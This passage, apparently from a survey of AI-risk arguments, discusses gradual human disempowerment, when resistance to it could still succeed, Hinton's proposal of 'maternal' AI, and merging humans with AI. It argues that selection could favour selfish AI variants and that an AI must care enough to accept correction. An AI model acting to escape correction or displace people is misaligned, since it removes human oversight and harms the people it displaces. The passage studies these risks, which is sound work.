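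Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds a gradual loss of human influence implausible because nobody in that scenario fights back. He observes that the many feedback loops Kulveit and colleagues describe all make the problem worse, whereas real societies argue about new technologies, organise against them and sometimes reverse course. He expects the prospect of superintelligence to cause upheaval before the technology arrives, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can start a run on a sound bank.

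Resistance of this kind is likely and could be dangerous. Its success would depend on timing. A strike hurts an employer who needs the workers, and a mass protest worries a government whose police might change sides. Both would become less effective as AI took over the work and the policing, so people who waited until they felt the loss might have few ways left to reverse it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost both their influence and every realistic way to restore it. It adds that depending on AI need not lead to permanent disempowerment.

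### Maternal care and merger

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people should try to build AI that cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Mohseni recounts that Hinton argued in August 2025 that an AI without such care would replace humans. A mother is far more intelligent and powerful than her baby, and it can't pay her, punish her or go elsewhere, but she still gets up at night when it cries.

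Hinton's proposal to give AI maternal care fits Mohseni's result, because it relies on care rather than exchange. But maternal care evolved because it helped mothers' genes spread through their babies. An AI that gave resources to humans would have fewer left for copying itself, so selection would favour selfish variants unless people or other AIs penalised them. Developers would have to train maternal care into AI and preserve it in every new version.

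A good mother also overrules her baby, but she expects it to grow up and make its own decisions, whereas humans might never catch up with AI. Mohseni finds that if people value being able to correct AI as well as their own comfort, the AI must care enough to accept correction. The better their oversight works, the more the AI must care, because effective oversight interferes more with its own goal.

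Altman suggested in *The Merge* that the merger he proposed could take many forms, from electrodes in the brain to a close friendship with a chatbot. He thought it had already begun, because phones and social media were shaping what people did and how they felt.

Merging humans with AI would end the conflict only if the combined beings kept human goals. The merger would last only if the human part contributed something or the machine part cared about keeping it. Otherwise, beings without the human part would have an advantage over those with it. Even in one of the most successful mergers in the history of life, the bacteria that became mitochondria kept only a few of their original genes. Some people would also refuse to merge or be unable to afford it, and they would still have to live beside something much more powerful.
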